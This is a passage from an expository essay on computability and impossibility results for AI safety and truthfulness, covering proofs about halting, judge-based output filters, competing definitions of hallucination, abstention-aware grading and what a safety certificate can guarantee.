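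Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the results about deduction rule out "100% guarantees of security", and that nobody can ever obtain a proof of complete safety. They give two reasons, the limits of deductive systems and people's ignorance of the exact laws of the physical world. The limits of deduction rule out a method that works for every system, but not a proof about a particular one. Ignorance of the physical world affects every system, because a proof covers only a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings, but this is equally true of bridges and aircraft.

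They consider probabilistic guarantees attainable. Suppose a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure. A system that failed once in 1,000 uses would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all, so testers can be fairly confident that this one fails less often. But if it is used a million times a day, it could stay within this limit and still fail almost 1,000 times daily. The estimate also assumes that future uses resemble the tests, which is doubtful if the system's surroundings change or people try to make it fail.

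### Building programs that are already proved

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) represent the desired behaviour by a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and determines whether the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can determine for every AI program whether the judge would approve all its outputs. Melo and colleagues argue that engineers don't need such a verifier, because they can start with components that they have proved to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Every system they build this way will have the property.

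Halting is the simplest example. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, so a network with finitely many layers always halts, and we can know this without inspecting the finished network.

For other properties, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter. The judge checks each of the network's outputs, and the system replaces any that fail with a standard output that passes. The system's final outputs therefore always pass the check, whatever the network has learned. For instance, if a network is supposed to report a probability but sometimes outputs 1.3, the filter can replace everything above 1 with 1.

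The filter checks the program's output, so it works only if the program halts. An AI agent that runs a language model in a loop might never stop, and Melo and colleagues recommend limiting the number of steps. They add that guaranteed halting also makes other properties decidable. That is true if inputs have a fixed length, as they assume, because someone could in principle try every input. Trying them all is infeasible in practice, since even 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs.

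If inputs can have any length, no algorithm can always decide whether a program is safe for every input, even if the program is guaranteed to halt. For any program T, we can write another program that runs T for n steps when its input has length n, then outputs something forbidden if T has halted and something harmless if not. This program always finishes, but it is safe for every input exactly when T never halts. Deciding whether each program of this kind is safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. A filter would still work, because it only has to check one output at a time.

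Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has already written the judge by expressing the goal as a computable function, and they acknowledge that defining it is the main obstacle in practice. A rule that a number must lie between 0 and 1 is easy to write, but a rule that advice must harm nobody is much harder, because harm depends on what the reader does and the judge evaluates only the text. Developers can train another network to act as the judge, but the proof then guarantees only that the system satisfies that network, which may be mistaken. Melo and colleagues make a similar point about the learned filters that AI companies already use, which have no proof behind them.

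The method also assumes that every input has at least one acceptable output. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car in fast traffic may have no safe default. Even if every action passes the judge, a long series of actions may have a result that the judge never assessed. Melo and colleagues have shown that proofs about well-designed systems are possible, but the properties that engineers can currently specify precisely enough for such proofs are modest compared with "does no harm".

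### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

The theorems about truthfulness depend on what counts as a failure. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers a world in which every question s has exactly one correct answer, f(s). It defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, the model answers at least one question incorrectly.

Their proof is another diagonal argument. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the questions and h₀, h₁, h₂, … the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model. Let f(s₀) be any answer except h₀'s answer to s₀, let f(s₁) be any answer except h₁'s answer to s₁, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. The list can include all models that run in polynomial time, as current ones do. If f(sᵢ) instead differs from the answers that all models up to hᵢ give to sᵢ, every model is wrong about infinitely many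 questions.

As in van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, the order of the quantifiers matters. The proof starts with the models and then constructs a world in which they fail, but it does not show that our world is like that. For any particular computable f, some program gives all the right answers, by definition. Xu and colleagues rule out a single training procedure that succeeds for every f. They say their theorem doesn't apply to models that learn about f from other sources, such as databases.

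They argue that hallucination is not negligible because the number of errors is infinite, but infinitely many errors can still be rare. If the first question comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on, a model that is wrong about every question after the thirtieth makes an error less than once in a billion questions. The title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) states this intermediate position.

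Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a model made of a database and a calculator, which answers a fixed set of questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, works out sums such as 3 + 8, and responds to everything else with "I don't know". By Xu and colleagues' formal definition, this model hallucinates whenever it says "I don't know", because that response does not match the correct answer, f(s). Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response, so by their definition the model never hallucinates.

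The two papers thus differ over whether abstaining is a failure. Xu and colleagues partly recognise this in their discussion, where they say that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but that one that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of Kalai and colleagues' work for general readers, separates accuracy from avoiding hallucination. It states that no model will ever be 100% accurate, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Neither paper settles whether a model can do what users want, which is to answer most of their questions and abstain only when it would otherwise be wrong.

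Kalai and colleagues prove a limit for base models, which have only learned to imitate their training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to guess one it has never seen. By an idea that goes back to Turing, the share of the data about people who appear only once is a good estimate of how often a new statement will be about someone who doesn't appear at all. Suppose the data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and a fifth are about people who appear only once. By the paper's formula, a calibrated base model, roughly one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, will almost certainly give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. Learning to predict text pushes a model towards calibration, but later training can change that, so the limit is operation-bounded.

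Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining hallucinations largely on how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores more on average than admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If t is 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it does better to abstain.

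### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Abstaining has a cost. At a 2026 conference on the foundations of responsible computing, Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can have all of these properties:

- Accurate: it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- Trusted: the members of some group assume that it is accurate.
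- Human-level: it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Let A be a system that judges whether programs always halt, and let G be a program built from A. G takes as input a program P and a record T of A's steps while judging P. G checks whether T is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts. If so, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and outputs something different from P's result. Otherwise, G stops.

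If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only after A has certified that P halts. But A cannot certify that G halts. If it did, someone could run G on its own text and the record of that verdict, and G would have to output something different from its own output. A also cannot answer that G fails to halt, because that would be false, so it has to answer "don't know". People who trust A, however, can prove in a few lines that G halts.

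A similar argument applies to safety. Suppose a checker for harmful programs always halts, does nothing harmful itself, and is both accurate and trusted. It will still be unable to certify some harmless program, even though people who trust the checker can prove that the program is harmless. Allowing approximate probabilities does not remove the problem. A checker that always halts and whose probabilities are within 0.25 of the truth must still abstain on some program that provably halts at least 99% of the time.

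As in Lucas's argument, the people's advantage comes from an extra premise, in this case that A is accurate. If that premise is wrong, they may "prove" something false. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people can outdo every machine, and people face a similar limit. For example, Ann cannot truthfully assert the sentence "Ann will never assert this sentence", but Bob can, and this does not show that Bob reasons better.

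A system that fails to solve even one problem of this kind is not human-level under the definition, so the theorem is compatible with a system that does better than people at almost everything. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their results concern the worst case. As with Gödel sentences, training A to recognise G only produces a new system with its own G.

### What a safety certificate can promise

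These theorems rule out a general guarantee of safety, but they don't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. They would do so only if proving one program safe required an algorithm that judges every program, and programmers disprove this whenever they prove that a particular loop will end. Misreading the theorems this way also discourages useful work, because developers who believed that no system could be proved safe would have no reason to choose a design that is easier to check.

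The theorems are more than a technicality, even though the programs in the proofs are contrived and real computers have finite memory. Finite memory makes halting decidable in principle, but a computer with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states. Melo and colleagues note that checking one computer in this way would take a much larger one.

Programs that aren't contrived can also be hard to judge. Alfonseca and colleagues describe Turing machines with five working states and two symbols. One of them runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts, and in 2016 nobody had proved whether about forty others ever halt. Volunteers settled all of these cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. They needed arguments designed for those machines, and no algorithm can produce such arguments for every program.

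No test could therefore satisfy a law that required it to sort every AI system into safe and unsafe without mistakes. A regulator could instead require developers to prove that a system has a stated property, for stated inputs and surroundings, and refuse to certify any system without such a proof. Some harmless systems would then go uncertified, and better checking software could not eliminate all such cases.
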